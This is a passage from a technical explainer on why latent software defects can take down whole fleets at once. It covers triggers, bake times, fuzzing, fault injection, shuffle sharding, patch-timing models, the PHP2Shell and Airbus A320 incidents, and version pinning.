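An **input** trigger is data that the program can't handle. Most such inputs reach one machine at a time, like the apostrophe that a passenger types into a ticket machine. An input endangers a fleet when every machine reads it, as with the setting at Fastly or the policy that Google copied to all its regions in 2025.

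**Expiry** means that something the software needs stops being valid. A common example is a certificate, a digital document that proves the identity of a program or computer until a fixed date. On 6 December 2018, customers of O2 in Britain and SoftBank in Japan lost mobile service because a certificate had expired in the Ericsson network software that both companies used. Expiry is similar to a clock trigger, but someone chose the date and wrote it into the certificate, so anyone can check it years in advance.

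| Trigger | Why the copies fail together | What ends the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | They reach the same date at the same moment | Waiting until the date has passed, or repairing the code |
| Load | Balancing and rerouting spread the pressure over all of them | Less traffic per machine, or repairing the code |
| Input | They all read the same data | Removing the data, once someone has identified it |
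| Expiry | They all depend on the same certificate or licence | Installing a new one, if the machines can still receive it |

These kinds can also combine. Microsoft's trigger was mainly load, but the load depended on the time of day in North America.

### Would longer bake times help?

If q is low because the rollout is short, one remedy is to lengthen it. The extra time helps only at a small stage, while most machines still run the old version. Microsoft's July update had more than three months of real use, but it was already on the whole fleet, so the first sign of trouble was the outage itself.

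For clock triggers, the benefit of a longer bake time depends on how often the date recurs. A bake time of a day includes one midnight, a week includes a weekend, and 31 days include the end of a month, when many companies close their accounts. For these triggers, q rises to 1 once the bake time covers a full cycle, so a somewhat longer wait is well worth it. Catching a fault that appears once a year takes a year, and the railway might have to wait four years for the 366th day of a leap year.

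One kind of clock fault is easier to catch with a staged rollout. Some programs count the milliseconds since they started, and a common type of counter runs out after 49.7 days. Each machine then fails 49.7 days after its own start. If the machines run without a restart, they fail in the order they were installed, starting with the canary. On the railway's 48-hour schedule, the canary would fail two days before the last group, and longer stages would give more warning.

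Longer bake times also make a rollout more likely to encounter the load that triggers a defect, but the chance grows slowly because that load may require several conditions at once. Suppose that maintenance reduces capacity on one working day in 20, and that Teams traffic moves to the Exchange gateways on one working day in 20, independently. Engineers would see each condition about once a month, but both together on only one working day in 400. A two-week rollout, with ten working days, would have about a 2.5% chance of including such a day.

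If the July update had still been on only 1% of Microsoft's gateway servers on 12 November, those servers would probably have locked up and the other 99% could have taken over their traffic. But that would have required a first stage of more than three months. An operator can't know in advance which change needs so long, so it would have to hold every change at the first stage for that time. If the railway released a version every week and kept each at 1% of the fleet for 16 weeks, it would have 16 canary groups, each running a different version. With the same 16-week hold, Meta's largest service, which gets a new version every three hours, would have almost 900.

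After short clock cycles, inputs are the triggers a canary is most likely to catch, because a longer bake time exposes it to more of what customers do. Fastly's trigger arrived 27 days after the deployment began. If the new software had still been on only 1% of the servers that day, and the same proportion of them had failed, about 0.85% of the network would have returned errors. But one case doesn't show that a month is generally enough. For a trigger that comes at random about every four months, q is 22% with a bake time of one month, 63% with four months, and 95% with a year.

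A longer bake time gives almost no protection against expiry. If every machine has the same certificate and it expires in two years, the canary will fail on the same day as the rest of the fleet. To catch the failure, the bake time would have to last as long as the certificate, and by then the machines still on the old version might have an expired certificate too.

Waiting also has a drawback for the machines that don't have the change yet. Office Watch describes the July update as a fix, so a first stage that lasted until November would have left 99% of the gateway servers with whatever problem the update repaired.

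## Finding latent defects early and limiting the damage

An operator can create a trigger on a few test machines instead of waiting for it to occur. In those tests, q in the detection formula becomes 1 for that trigger, and a fault that appears once every four years can show up in an afternoon. Because nobody can test every trigger, operators also design their services so that a missed defect stops only part of the fleet and engineers can repair it quickly.

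### Setting the clock forward

The railway could set one ticket machine's clock to 11:55 p.m. on 30 December of the next leap year and keep selling tickets. Version 8 would crash five minutes later. The same method finds certificates about to expire. A test machine whose clock runs 60 days ahead rejects a certificate 60 days before the rest of the fleet does.

The developers of openSUSE, a version of the Linux operating system, test thousands of programs with the clock set ahead, usually by 15 years, because one of them expects some software to stay in use that long, according to a note on GitHub. One concern is that many programs store the time as the number of seconds since 1970, in a format that can't go above 2,147,483,647, and they will reach that limit at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. Wiedemann (2022), in *reproducible builds status 2022-08*, listed a backup program and a programming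 language among the software that failed to build with a 2038 clock. DeMaio (2026), in *Open-Source Community Tackling Y2K38 Epoch*, reports failures in compilers, editors and system components, and developers have already fixed several of them.

Testing with a false date takes little effort, but it doesn't change every time value that software uses. Datefudge, a Linux tool that gives a single program a false date, leaves the timestamps on files unchanged, according to Launchpad's *Binary package “datefudge” in ubuntu lunar*. Changing the date also doesn't speed up a counter that measures time since a machine was switched on. The control units for the Boeing 787's generators had such a counter, which overflowed after 248 days of continuous power. (A signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second would last 248.6 days.) Boeing noticed the fault in its laboratory after eight months of continuous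 power, according to Aviation Today's *Boeing 787 Power Issue to Receive Software Fix* (2015). Engineers can run the same test in minutes if they can start the counter just below its limit.

### Load tests

A useful load test covers every type of machine in production, including powerful servers like the ones Microsoft mostly left out when it tested its July update. It also applies more load than the busiest normal hour brings, since maintenance or a failure elsewhere can add to the peak.

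Operators can test with realistic traffic by sending a single live server a growing share of real requests while the others stand by to take over. If Microsoft had done this with one of its most powerful gateway servers, that server would probably have locked up at about the load that locked up the fleet in November. Even when this kind of test works, users whose requests are on the failing server will notice.

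Load tests are also slow. Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) report in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* that each test can take a day or more to set up and run, so a team can't try every combination of traffic, capacity and settings. Their mathematical model of servers and queues shows within milliseconds which combinations risk a lasting overload, and in their experience it finds such problems in hours instead of weeks. But a model includes only behaviour that engineers know about, so it would not have revealed an unknown defect in Windows.

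### Fuzzing

Fuzzing searches for inputs that trigger latent defects. A program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of random or malformed inputs to the software and records any crashes. Most modern fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and vary them to create more.

A fuzzer that varied CrowdStrike's data files would probably soon have tried a non-wildcard criterion for the 21st input. It would have found the fault only if it ran the sensor itself, not just the validator.

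Google's OSS-Fuzz service fuzzes important open-source programs for free. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026) reports that it has found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs since 2016. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) examined 878 of the projects. OSS-Fuzz tests most of them once a day, typically for about ten minutes. The first session found a bug in 36% of the projects. The rate fell to 20% in the second session and below 5% by the 26th, then stayed at around 2%.

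The high rate at the start suggests that many established programs contain latent defects that a few minutes of fuzzing can expose. Later sessions are still worthwhile because developers keep adding faults. *Raise or Check?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 77% of the bugs OSS-Fuzz detected were recent. The paper also cites a finding that about 9% of fuzzing builds fail, and a version that doesn't build gets no testing.

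Fuzzing can miss many bugs even after years. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes 29 vulnerabilities that a researcher found in GStreamer, a program for playing media, after it had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years. The fuzzers had reached only about 19% of its code. Fuzzers can also miss bugs in code they do reach. In another of GitHub's examples, a fuzzer ran a function 1,910 times without trying 4,312, the one value that made it divide by zero.

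Fuzzers are also poor at finding faults that appear only in long runs or with very large inputs, because they usually stop each run after a few milliseconds. One defect in a PDF library took 12 hours to trigger, and one in a data-processing library needed an input of more than two gigabytes.

AI models now find some bugs that fuzzers miss. In January 2026, the OpenSSL project announced twelve new vulnerabilities in its encryption library, which has 139 fuzzers. An AI system from the security company AISLE had found all twelve, according to a post quoted by Schneier in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*. Paganini (2026) reports in *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs* that Google used AI to help fix 1,072 security bugs in two Chrome releases, more than in the previous 23 combined. The main burden is now repairing what the tools find. Google's *From finding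 to fixing reducing maintainer burden with automated patches* describes an AI agent that drafts repairs for OSS-Fuzz projects.

### Fault injection

Some defects are in code that runs only when something else fails. Fault injection tests that code by causing failures on purpose. Netflix pioneered the practice with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down live servers at random.

*Scaling Mobile Chaos Testing with AI-Driven Test Execution* (Marcano, Mikowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber tests its apps. A trip request passes through about 500 internal services, and the trip should still go ahead if a minor one fails. Every night, an AI model uses the apps to carry out 47 important tasks, such as ordering a ride, while another system causes requests to minor services to fail or time out. The faults affect only test accounts, so they don't disrupt real trips. Uber also runs each test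 without the fault to rule out unrelated causes of failure.

More than 180,000 test runs at Uber uncovered 23 weaknesses that its other tests had missed. Twelve were severe enough to stop people from ordering trips or food. Doing the same runs by hand would have taken about 39,000 hours.

Once a weakness was found, the median repair took 64 days, whereas Uber aims to fix bugs within a day if they are already blocking trips. Marcano and colleagues explain that teams postponed the repairs because no customers had been affected yet.

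Fault injection also finds only the failures that engineers think to cause. Uber's tests covered only faults in services that were supposed to be non-essential. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compares two sets of faults in OpenStack, a widely used cloud program, one written by AI and the other taken from a fixed catalogue. The two sets exposed different weaknesses. Emergency switches need this kind of test too. Cloudflare could have found the bug behind its December 2025 outage if it had tried its kill switch on a test server with the same type of rule.

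### Using feature flags to exercise dormant code

An operator can use a feature flag to turn on dormant code for 1% of machines, then 10% and so on, with a bake time after each step. The operator also has to make sure the code actually runs. For Google's quota checks, that would have meant adding a test policy that used them.

Even a feature flag might not have exposed Google's fault, because the code crashed only on blank fields, and a correct test policy would have passed in every region. Flags therefore work best when tests also include malformed inputs, and they can't expose a fault triggered by a date that hasn't arrived. They also make software harder to test, since ten independent on/off flags allow 1,024 combinations of settings.

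### Cells and shuffle sharding

A cell is a separate copy of a service, with its own servers and data, that handles only some customers. If one customer's request crashes every server that receives it, the damage stays within that customer's cell. Cloudflare has begun to divide its systems this way. Its Workers service, which runs customers' programs, has separate copies for different groups of customers, and free customers get new versions first.

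Shuffle sharding limits the damage further by giving each customer its own combination of servers. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* uses an example with eight servers, though each server could also be a whole cell. Eight servers make 28 pairs (8 × 7 / 2). Suppose 2,800 customers are spread evenly over those pairs, and one customer's requests crash both of its servers. The 99 other customers with the same pair lose service too. Another 12 pairs include one of the crashed servers, so 1,200 customers lose only one of their two servers. The remaining 15 pairs, with 1,500 customers, are unaffected.

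| Arrangement of eight servers | Customers who lose every server | Customers who lose one of two | Customers unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every customer uses all eight | 2,800 | 0 | 0 |
| Four fixed pairs | 700 | 0 | 2,100 |
| All 28 possible pairs | 100 | 1,200 | 1,500 |

The 1,200 customers in the middle column stay online only if their software tries the other server when the first doesn't answer. The six working servers then carry about 29% more traffic, so they need spare capacity.

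The overlap between customers shrinks quickly as the pool of servers grows. Amazon's Route 53, a service that tells browsers where to find websites, assigns each website four of 2,048 virtual servers, which allows about 730 billion combinations. No two websites share more than two servers. Grafana Labs' *Configure shuffle sharding* gives a smaller example, in which each customer gets four of 50 partitions and two customers have a 71% chance of sharing none.

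The main drawback of small cells is that they need more idle capacity. When one of eight shared servers fails, each of the others takes on about 14% more work, but when one server in a fixed pair fails, the other's work doubles. AWS says shuffle sharding usually adds no cost, though Grafana Labs warns that it can load some partitions more heavily than others.

Both methods protect against a trigger that comes from one customer, such as the setting that set off Fastly's outage, but not against one that is a date or a change sent to every cell at once.

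### Random delays

Machines can overload a shared service by acting at the same time. If a railway's 10,000 ticket machines all fetch the new fare list at 3 a.m., the fare server receives 10,000 requests at once. If each machine first waits a random time of up to an hour, the server receives about three requests a second. The delay also limits the damage from a bad list. If the railway withdraws the list after five minutes, only about 830 machines will have fetched it. The drawback is that some machines sell tickets at the old prices for up to an hour.

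The 787's four main generator control units each had a counter that started when the unit was switched on, so if a crew switched them all on together, they would all stop together 248 days later. The aircraft would then lose its alternating-current power, even in flight. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, ordered airlines to reset the counters by switching the power off at least every 120 days. In its order in the Federal Register (2015), it estimated that each reset would cost $85 per aircraft. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced this routine with new software.

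The railway could likewise restart each ticket machine once a month to keep a 49.7-day counter from running out. Restarting each machine at a random time would avoid taking many out of service at once.

### When a program cannot read new data

A program that can't read a new file can often keep using the previous one. Cloudflare calls this "fail stale" and now does it where possible. With this rule, its servers would have rejected the oversized bot-detection file in November 2025 and continued with one a few minutes older.

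The old file becomes less useful with time. A ticket machine with last month's list of stolen cards accepts every card stolen since. The rule also doesn't help when the program can read the new data but that data causes harm later, as Fastly's valid customer setting did.

If no usable old file exists, the program must either continue without the check (fail open) or refuse service (fail closed). The choice depends on which mistake does more harm. Cloudflare's bot detection now fails open, because letting in some bots is better than taking a website offline. A program that controls access to medical records should usually fail closed. In Google's Service Control, skipping the quota check for an hour would have let some customers exceed their quotas, but skipping the permission check could have exposed customer data.

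Failing open also gives attackers a reason to crash a security check, so engineers have to decide for each check whether it should fail open. Cloudflare's teams reviewed how every product critical to customer traffic could fail. To prevent new mistakes, Cloudflare wrote mandatory coding rules, and AI reviewers flag code that breaks them. One rule bans the command that crashed the traffic program in November instead of handling the error.

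### Restarting without another overload

Removing the cause of an overload doesn't always end it. Alvaro and colleagues simulate a server that can answer 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. If a user's software gets no answer within nine seconds, it resends the request, up to three times. When traffic rises to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, a queue builds up.

Once about 100 requests are waiting, a new one takes about ten seconds to reach the front. By then the user's software has timed out and sent another. The server spends its time on abandoned requests, while the repeats keep the queue full. In the simulation, the queue still hadn't emptied 600 seconds after traffic returned to normal. Limiting new requests to 8 a second let the server recover quickly.

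Restarting a whole fleet can cause the same problem because all the machines reconnect at once, as Google's did in June 2025. AWS had a similar failure that October. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a fault disrupted its DynamoDB database for just under three hours, but the whole incident lasted fourteen and a half. Panto's *Inside AWS Latest Outage* explains that the system managing AWS's physical servers had to use the database to regularly renew a "lease" on each server. Thousands of leases expired during the outage. When the database came back, the system tried to renew them all and made no progress until engineers limited the incoming work and restarted many of the system's machines.

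Operators can avoid this by restarting machines in batches, as Microsoft did in November 2026, and by admitting only as much traffic as the working machines can handle. Software that retries should wait a random and increasing time between attempts. These measures make some users wait longer, including some whom the service might have served immediately.

### Emergency access

Engineers also need a way to reach the broken machines. As in 2019, Cloudflare's engineers struggled to do this in both of the company's large outages in 2025, because the company protects its internal tools with its own security products, which it acknowledged kept staff from the tools they needed. The page where customers log in to change their settings also relied on one of Cloudflare's products, Turnstile, which tests whether a visitor is a person or a bot. When Turnstile failed in November, many customers who weren't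 already logged in could not log in.

Cloudflare had emergency access, but only a handful of people could use it, and it reached few tools. During Code Orange, the company identified the tools engineers need to diagnose and repair an outage, and built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services. On 7 April 2026, after smaller exercises, more than 200 employees practised using them. The exercise was meant to ensure that people could use these rarely needed routes under pressure. A separate team practised keeping customers informed. Cloudflare's account of the program includes no recovery times, so it is hard to judge how much faster the next repair would be.

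Backup access also gives attackers another way in, so it needs its own strong checks, which must work when the main network is down. The company has to repeat the exercises because staff and tools change, and even a one-hour drill for 200 people takes 200 hours of work.

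## How long to test an urgent security or safety fix

A staged rollout delays an update for every machine outside the canary. The delay matters little for a new feature, but if attackers know about a security flaw, each hour of delay leaves the remaining machines open to attack. Skipping the wait is also risky, as the 2019 Cloudflare and 2024 CrowdStrike outages showed.

### A simple model

Suppose the railway has a fix for a security flaw in its ticket machines. It installs the fix on a small first stage, waits T hours, and then installs it everywhere. Assume that any severe fault in the fix would appear during the wait. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on five quantities:

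- d, the chance that the fix has a severe fault
- f, the first stage's share of the fleet
- H, the harm a bad fix does to one machine
- λ, the chance per hour that attackers break into an unfixed machine
- B, the harm of one break-in

The wait spares a share 1 − f of the fleet from a bad fix, so it prevents an average harm of d(1 − f)H per machine. The extra break-ins cost about λTB per machine. Waiting therefore pays as long as

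d(1 − f)H > λTB

Take d = 0.001, f = 0.01, H = 1, λ = 0.00001 and B = 100, so that one break-in does as much harm as a bad fix does to 100 machines. The left side is 0.00099 and the right side is 0.001 × T, which allows a wait of 0.99 hours, or 59 minutes. (The formula slightly overstates the cost, since machines in the first stage already have the fix. Leaving them out makes the limit exactly one hour.)

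The limit is inversely proportional to the attack rate:

| Attack rate λ, per machine-hour | Break-ins across 10,000 machines | Longest wait that pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | One in six weeks | 99 hours |
| 0.000001 | One in four days | 9.9 hours |
| 0.00001 | One in ten hours | 59 minutes |
| 0.0001 | One an hour | 6 minutes |
| 0.001 | Ten an hour | 36 seconds |

Waiting right up to these limits is no better than releasing the fix to everyone immediately, so the best wait is shorter. Suppose severe faults take ten minutes on average to appear, and a fault that is still hidden has the same chance of appearing in each minute. With λ = 0.00001, each extra minute of waiting prevents more harm than it allows until about 18 minutes, when five in six faults would have appeared. If faults took more than an hour on average to appear, any wait would allow more harm than it prevented.

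The model treats the attack rate as constant, but publishing a fix often raises it, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. A company that runs all its own servers can test a fix before outsiders see it, but sending a fix to customers gives attackers a chance to study it.

The model also adds up harm one machine at a time. If 100 ticket machines fail, most passengers can use another, but if all 10,000 fail, nobody can buy a ticket, which favours a longer wait. But attackers who break into one machine may use it to reach the rest, which favours a shorter wait. The fix may also fail to close the vulnerability.

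B and H measure different kinds of loss, since a break-in can expose secrets while a bad fix stops machines from working. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams base their economic model of patching on the same trade-off between confidentiality and availability. A bank and a railway could reasonably wait different lengths of time before deploying the same fix.

### How often patches are faulty

*Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) models when administrators should install other companies' patches. The chance that a patch will turn out to be bad falls with time, as other users try it, while the chance of a break-in rises. Under the model, the administrator should install the patch once the chance that it is bad, multiplied by the cost of recovering from a bad patch, is no greater than the chance of a break-in multiplied by the cost of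 recovering from one.

To estimate how often patches are bad, Beattie and colleagues examined 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in a public list of security flaws. Of the 112 flaws with patches, 20 (18%) had a patch that the vendor later revised or withdrew. The median time before the vendor announced a problem was 17.5 days, and the longest was 500. They suggested installing patches after either 10 or 30 days, because the discovery of problems seemed to slow at those points, but 20 bad patches is a small sample. Shostack, a co-author, wrote on a mailing list that administrators remember bad patches and forget the ones that worked.

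With d = 18%, the railway could wait a week. But a vendor may revise a patch for a minor reason. The study counted one Microsoft patch as bad for six months, although it caused trouble only in the last two, after a later update conflicted with it. If one revised patch in ten had a severe fault, d would be 1.8% and the railway could wait only about 18 hours.

Meta's more recent failure rates cover ordinary releases and include minor faults, so the value of 0.001 in the example is an assumption. A company should replace it with a rate from its own record of severe failures.

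Beattie and colleagues admitted in a footnote that their advice would work much less well if everyone followed it, because an administrator who waits ten days relies on other people to find the problems. In a staged rollout, the vendor chooses who gets the fix first and monitors their machines.

### How soon attacks begin

Waiting ten days to patch was less dangerous in 2002 than it is now. Beattie and colleagues cited earlier research that found attacks peaked long after a patch came out. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates the mean time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, so attacks often begin before a patch exists. Rapid7, a security company, counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed attacks in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

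Despite the negative average, many flaws are never attacked, and λ for those is close to zero. But λ may be high from the first minute for a flaw that attackers are already using when its patch arrives.

AI can also raise λ. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) warned in June that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attack. AI also helps find far more flaws, as it did in Chrome, so operators have more fixes to install. An operator that installs 1,000 fixes a month, each with a 0.1% chance of a severe fault, should expect about one severe fault a month. Combining many fixes in one release means fewer rollouts to watch but doesn't remove the faults.

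Bake time is usually a tiny part of the delay in applying a fix. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quotes figures from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches. In 2025, organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier. The median full repair took 43 days. A one-hour canary would add about 0.1% to that time.

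### PHP2Shell, October 2026

PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, needed emergency patches in October 2026 for two flaws known as PHP2Shell. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that the flaws were more than a decade old. Researchers had found several worrying bugs in 2024, which went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, a team at the security company Calif used AI to develop working attacks that could let an intruder run code on a server without logging in.

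The PHP Foundation, which maintains the PHP language, took part in a months-long effort to get fixes to the largest web hosts before the public release on 21 October. This was a staged rollout, but unlike in an ordinary canary release, the early recipients had to keep the fixes secret, and each additional recipient made a leak more likely.

Some attackers learned of the flaws early. Tsai (2026) quotes Amazon's finding in *PHP2Shell* that one of its honeypots (decoy servers that record attacks) received an attempt on 17 October, four days before the release. More attempts followed between 02:00 and 08:00 UTC on 21 October, before the patches were due at 14:00. Amazon couldn't tell whether any of them would have worked on a real system.

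TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) describes a broken embargo that led some websites to shut down as a precaution, but Whittaker thinks the embargo largely held. Both may be right, since details leaked but few attackers seem to have had a working exploit.

When the PHP patches came out, operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the right package and how to tell whether it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Testing was not the main obstacle, and an up-to-date list of machines and their software would have saved many operators more time than skipping a canary.

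Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports mass activity by attackers soon after the release, but little of it seems to have succeeded. A honeypot recorded the first confirmed success on 24 October, and a day later researchers found traces of a campaign that had taken over 25 servers. Tsai links to one explanation, that the attack has to hit the same "slot" on a server, which is hard when other visitors' requests keep changing the order.

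These figures give a rough attack rate. If one million servers stayed vulnerable for the first four days and attackers broke into 25 of them, λ was about 0.00000026 per machine-hour. With the other values from the example, that rate allows a 38-hour wait. If the true number of break-ins was ten times higher, the limit falls to just under four hours. A short wait was still the sensible choice on 21 October, because nobody could yet know how hard the attack would be. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. The low number of break-ins doesn't settle the question, since quick patching and precautionary shutdowns may have helped keep it low.

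The emergency patches also didn't end the problem. *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a related bug that did not get an emergency patch. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reports that another flaw reopened the same path of attack in November.

### Faster procedures for emergencies

An operator can shorten the canary stage to minutes, which is long enough to reveal faults like those at Cloudflare in 2019 and CrowdStrike. But a short test covers few uses. The railway's 100 canary machines make about 140 sales in ten minutes, so by the rule of three, they have a 95% chance of revealing a fault only if it affects at least 1 sale in 46. Choosing machines at the busiest stations would increase the number of sales tested.

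The operator can also fix the most exposed machines first. Suppose attackers can reach 1,000 of the railway's machines from the internet (λ = 0.0001), while the other 9,000 are on a private network (λ = 0.000001). The longest worthwhile wait is six minutes for the exposed machines and almost ten hours for the others. The railway could test the fix on a few exposed machines for five minutes, then install it on the rest of that group. It could wait until the evening to install it on the private network, after the 1,000 exposed machines had run the fix for hours.

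A temporary block reduces the attack rate while the full fix is in testing. If it stops 90% of attacks, the one-hour limit becomes ten hours. For PHP2Shell, the developer Vincent Schmalbach suggested turning off a feature that tracks upload progress and rejecting the type of request that browsers use to send files. The block also stopped visitors from uploading files. Tsai quotes Schmalbach's warning that these steps were unofficial, and a PHP developer's reply that only an upgrade would solve the problem.

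Blocks need a short canary of their own, since they are configuration changes, like the one that caused Cloudflare's outage of December 2025.

### Official deadlines

On 10 June 2026, CISA issued BOD 26-04, a directive that sets deadlines for US federal agencies to fix security flaws. Agencies must meet these deadlines from 7 December 2026. Automox, which sells patching software, notes that the old rules allowed 15 days for flaws in systems reachable from the internet and about two weeks for flaws that attackers were known to use.

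The new deadline depends on whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can reach the machine from the internet, whether they can automate the whole attack, and whether it gives them full control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all sixteen combinations, which reduce to these:

| Other conditions that apply | Attackers already use the flaw | No known attacks |
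|---|---|---|
| Reachable, automatable and full control | 3 days | 3 days |
| Reachable, and either automatable or full control | 3 days | 14 days |
| Automatable and full control, but not reachable | 3 days | 60 days |
| Only reachable, or only automatable | 14 days | 60 days |
| Only full control, or none | 14 days | Next major upgrade |

If attackers already use a flaw that gives full control, an agency with a three-day deadline must also check whether anyone has broken in.

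Like the model, the directive gives machines with a higher λ or B less time. CISA found that at one large agency, only 1% of flaws would fall under the three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent. In a LinkedIn post that CyberScoop quoted, he wrote that he doubts more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

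Three days leave enough time for a canary of an hour, or even a night. But CISA's accompanying guidance recommends that agencies collect evidence of any break-in and apply critical patches within 2 to 24 hours after CISA lists a flaw as exploited, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. For PHP2Shell, CISA gave agencies until Thursday 29 October, eight days after the patches were made public (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

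Agencies can also gain time by reducing the danger. For example, taking a machine off the internet can move it to a later deadline. FedRAMP (2026), the program that certifies cloud services for the US government, lets providers use a temporary measure that makes a flaw unreachable or impossible to exploit automatically. The flaw may then not need a full repair.

### The Airbus A320 recall of November 2025

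Unlike announcing a security flaw, announcing a safety defect doesn't help an attacker. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down and lost altitude without a command from its pilots. The crew diverted to Tampa, and at least 15 people went to hospital.

On 28 November, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need. The problem affected one software version in the ELAC, the computer that controls the aircraft's pitch and roll through its elevators and ailerons. About 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service, needed a repair. Europe's aviation regulator ordered airlines to complete the repair before the aircraft carried passengers again.

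Reverting to the previous software version fixed most aircraft and took two or three hours. Some older aircraft needed new hardware. By 1 December, Airbus reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed repair.

Going back to the old version made d much smaller than it would have been for new code. The old version was already certified and had a record of real flights, so a canary would have revealed little. Without the rollback, Airbus would have had to write, test and certify a new version while the aircraft either stayed on the ground or flew with the defect. A rollback can bring back problems that the newer version had solved, but here waiting could have led to a crash. PHP's developers could not roll back, because the flaws were older than every version they still supported.

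Radiation corrupts data in one aircraft at a time, so the defect was unlikely to make the whole fleet fail together. The recall, however, took thousands of aircraft out of service in one weekend. Most of the delay before the repair was spent finding the cause, since 29 days passed between the JetBlue flight and the recall.

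## Version pinning and customer control over update timing

A vendor can release an update in stages, but many customers also decide when to install it. With version pinning, a customer stays on a named version until they choose to move to another. A hospital that always waits a month to install updates avoids any fault that other customers discover within that month, even if the vendor doesn't use canary releases.

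### How customers delay an update

CrowdStrike lets customers run the latest version of its sensor (N) on some machines and stay one or two versions behind (N-1 or N-2) on others. A hospital might run N on its office computers and N-2 in its operating theatres. InventiveHQ's *How to manage CrowdStrike sensor versions* gives a timeline in which early adopters get a new sensor first and customers on N get it four days later. That same day, customers on N-1 move to the previous latest version, and customers on N-2 move up as well. Everyone on N-1 therefore changes version on the same day, but to a version that other customers have already used for a full release cycle.

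With a deferral period, the customer installs each release a fixed time after it comes out. How long this keeps the fleet split between versions depends on how often the vendor releases. Suppose half the customers wait seven days. With monthly releases, the fleet runs two versions for a week and then a single version for about three weeks. With weekly releases, the half that waits is always one version behind.

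A maintenance window is a time when the customer allows changes, such as Sunday from 2 to 4 a.m. Maintenance windows on different days spread an update over a week, but customers who all choose Sunday night install it together. CrowdStrike's customers can also block sensor updates at certain times, according to InventiveHQ's *How to configure CrowdStrike sensor update policies*.

A release channel is a stream of versions that have passed a certain amount of testing. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes the channels of Debian, a version of Linux. New software enters the "unstable" channel and moves to "testing" after 2 to 10 days, while the "stable" channel has a separate release process. Users choose a channel once, and that choice sets the delay for every update.

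### The effective number of versions

Suppose 50% of a fleet runs N, 30% runs N-1 and 20% runs N-2. The fleet has three versions, but it is less varied than a fleet with a third of its machines on each. The effective number of versions accounts for this:

1 / (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 1 / 0.38 ≈ 2.6

The 0.38 is the chance that two machines picked at random run the same version. Three equal shares would give an effective number of versions of 3, and shares of 90%, 5% and 5% would give 1.2.

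This number overstates the protection because it is calculated as if the versions had nothing in common. But each version inherits most of its code, including undiscovered defects, from the one before.

| First version with the defect | Share of the fleet that has it |
|---|---|
| N | 50% |
| N-1 | 80% |
| N-2 or earlier | 100% |

An undiscovered defect moves down this table as it ages. With monthly releases, it is on half the fleet in its first month, 80% in its second and every machine from the third month on. Part of the fleet therefore escapes the failure only if the defect is triggered within two months of its release. If the trigger occurs at random, about once every four months on average, the chance of that is 39%.

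Many defects stay hidden for years. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) examines security flaws in packages, the ready-made components that programmers build into their software. It reports a median of about 71 months between the first release of a vulnerable version and the flaw's publication. A customer who stayed two monthly versions behind would still have had almost all of those flaws.

Version pinning mainly protects customers against faulty updates pushed by the vendor. If version N crashes at startup, customers on N-1 and N-2 keep working and can refuse to upgrade. But if half the fleet is already on N, that half still goes down, whereas a first rollout stage of 1% would have limited the damage to 1% of the fleet.

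### Why pinned CrowdStrike customers still crashed

Customers who kept their CrowdStrike sensors a version or two behind got no protection on 19 July 2024, because their policy applied only to the sensor program and the failure came from a data file. CrowdStrike wrote afterwards that customers have "complete control over the deployment of the sensor", which was true, but that control didn't extend to the data files.

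The older sensors also had the faulty code, which was almost five months old by then. CrowdStrike had to add its fix to every Windows sensor version from 7.11 onwards. Customers who had pinned their machines to a version older than 7.11 were not affected.

CrowdStrike has since extended customer control to the data files. Its *Default content update policy* lets customers receive each category of file early, receive it with the general release, or pause it. Customers who choose the general release can add a delay of 1 to 72 hours. Customers can also pin a category to one version of its content, and CrowdStrike's *Content update policy* shows how to apply such settings to a particular group of machines.

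CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty July 2024 file after 78 minutes, so a two-hour delay would have protected a customer's machines but a one-hour delay would not. This assumes that enough other customers received the file immediately for the company to notice the crashes. At 10 to 12 files a day, the longest delay, 72 hours, leaves a machine 30 to 36 files behind in recognising new attacks.

It is unclear how many customers use these controls. There is better evidence about a similar choice that programmers make.

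### Waiting periods for software packages

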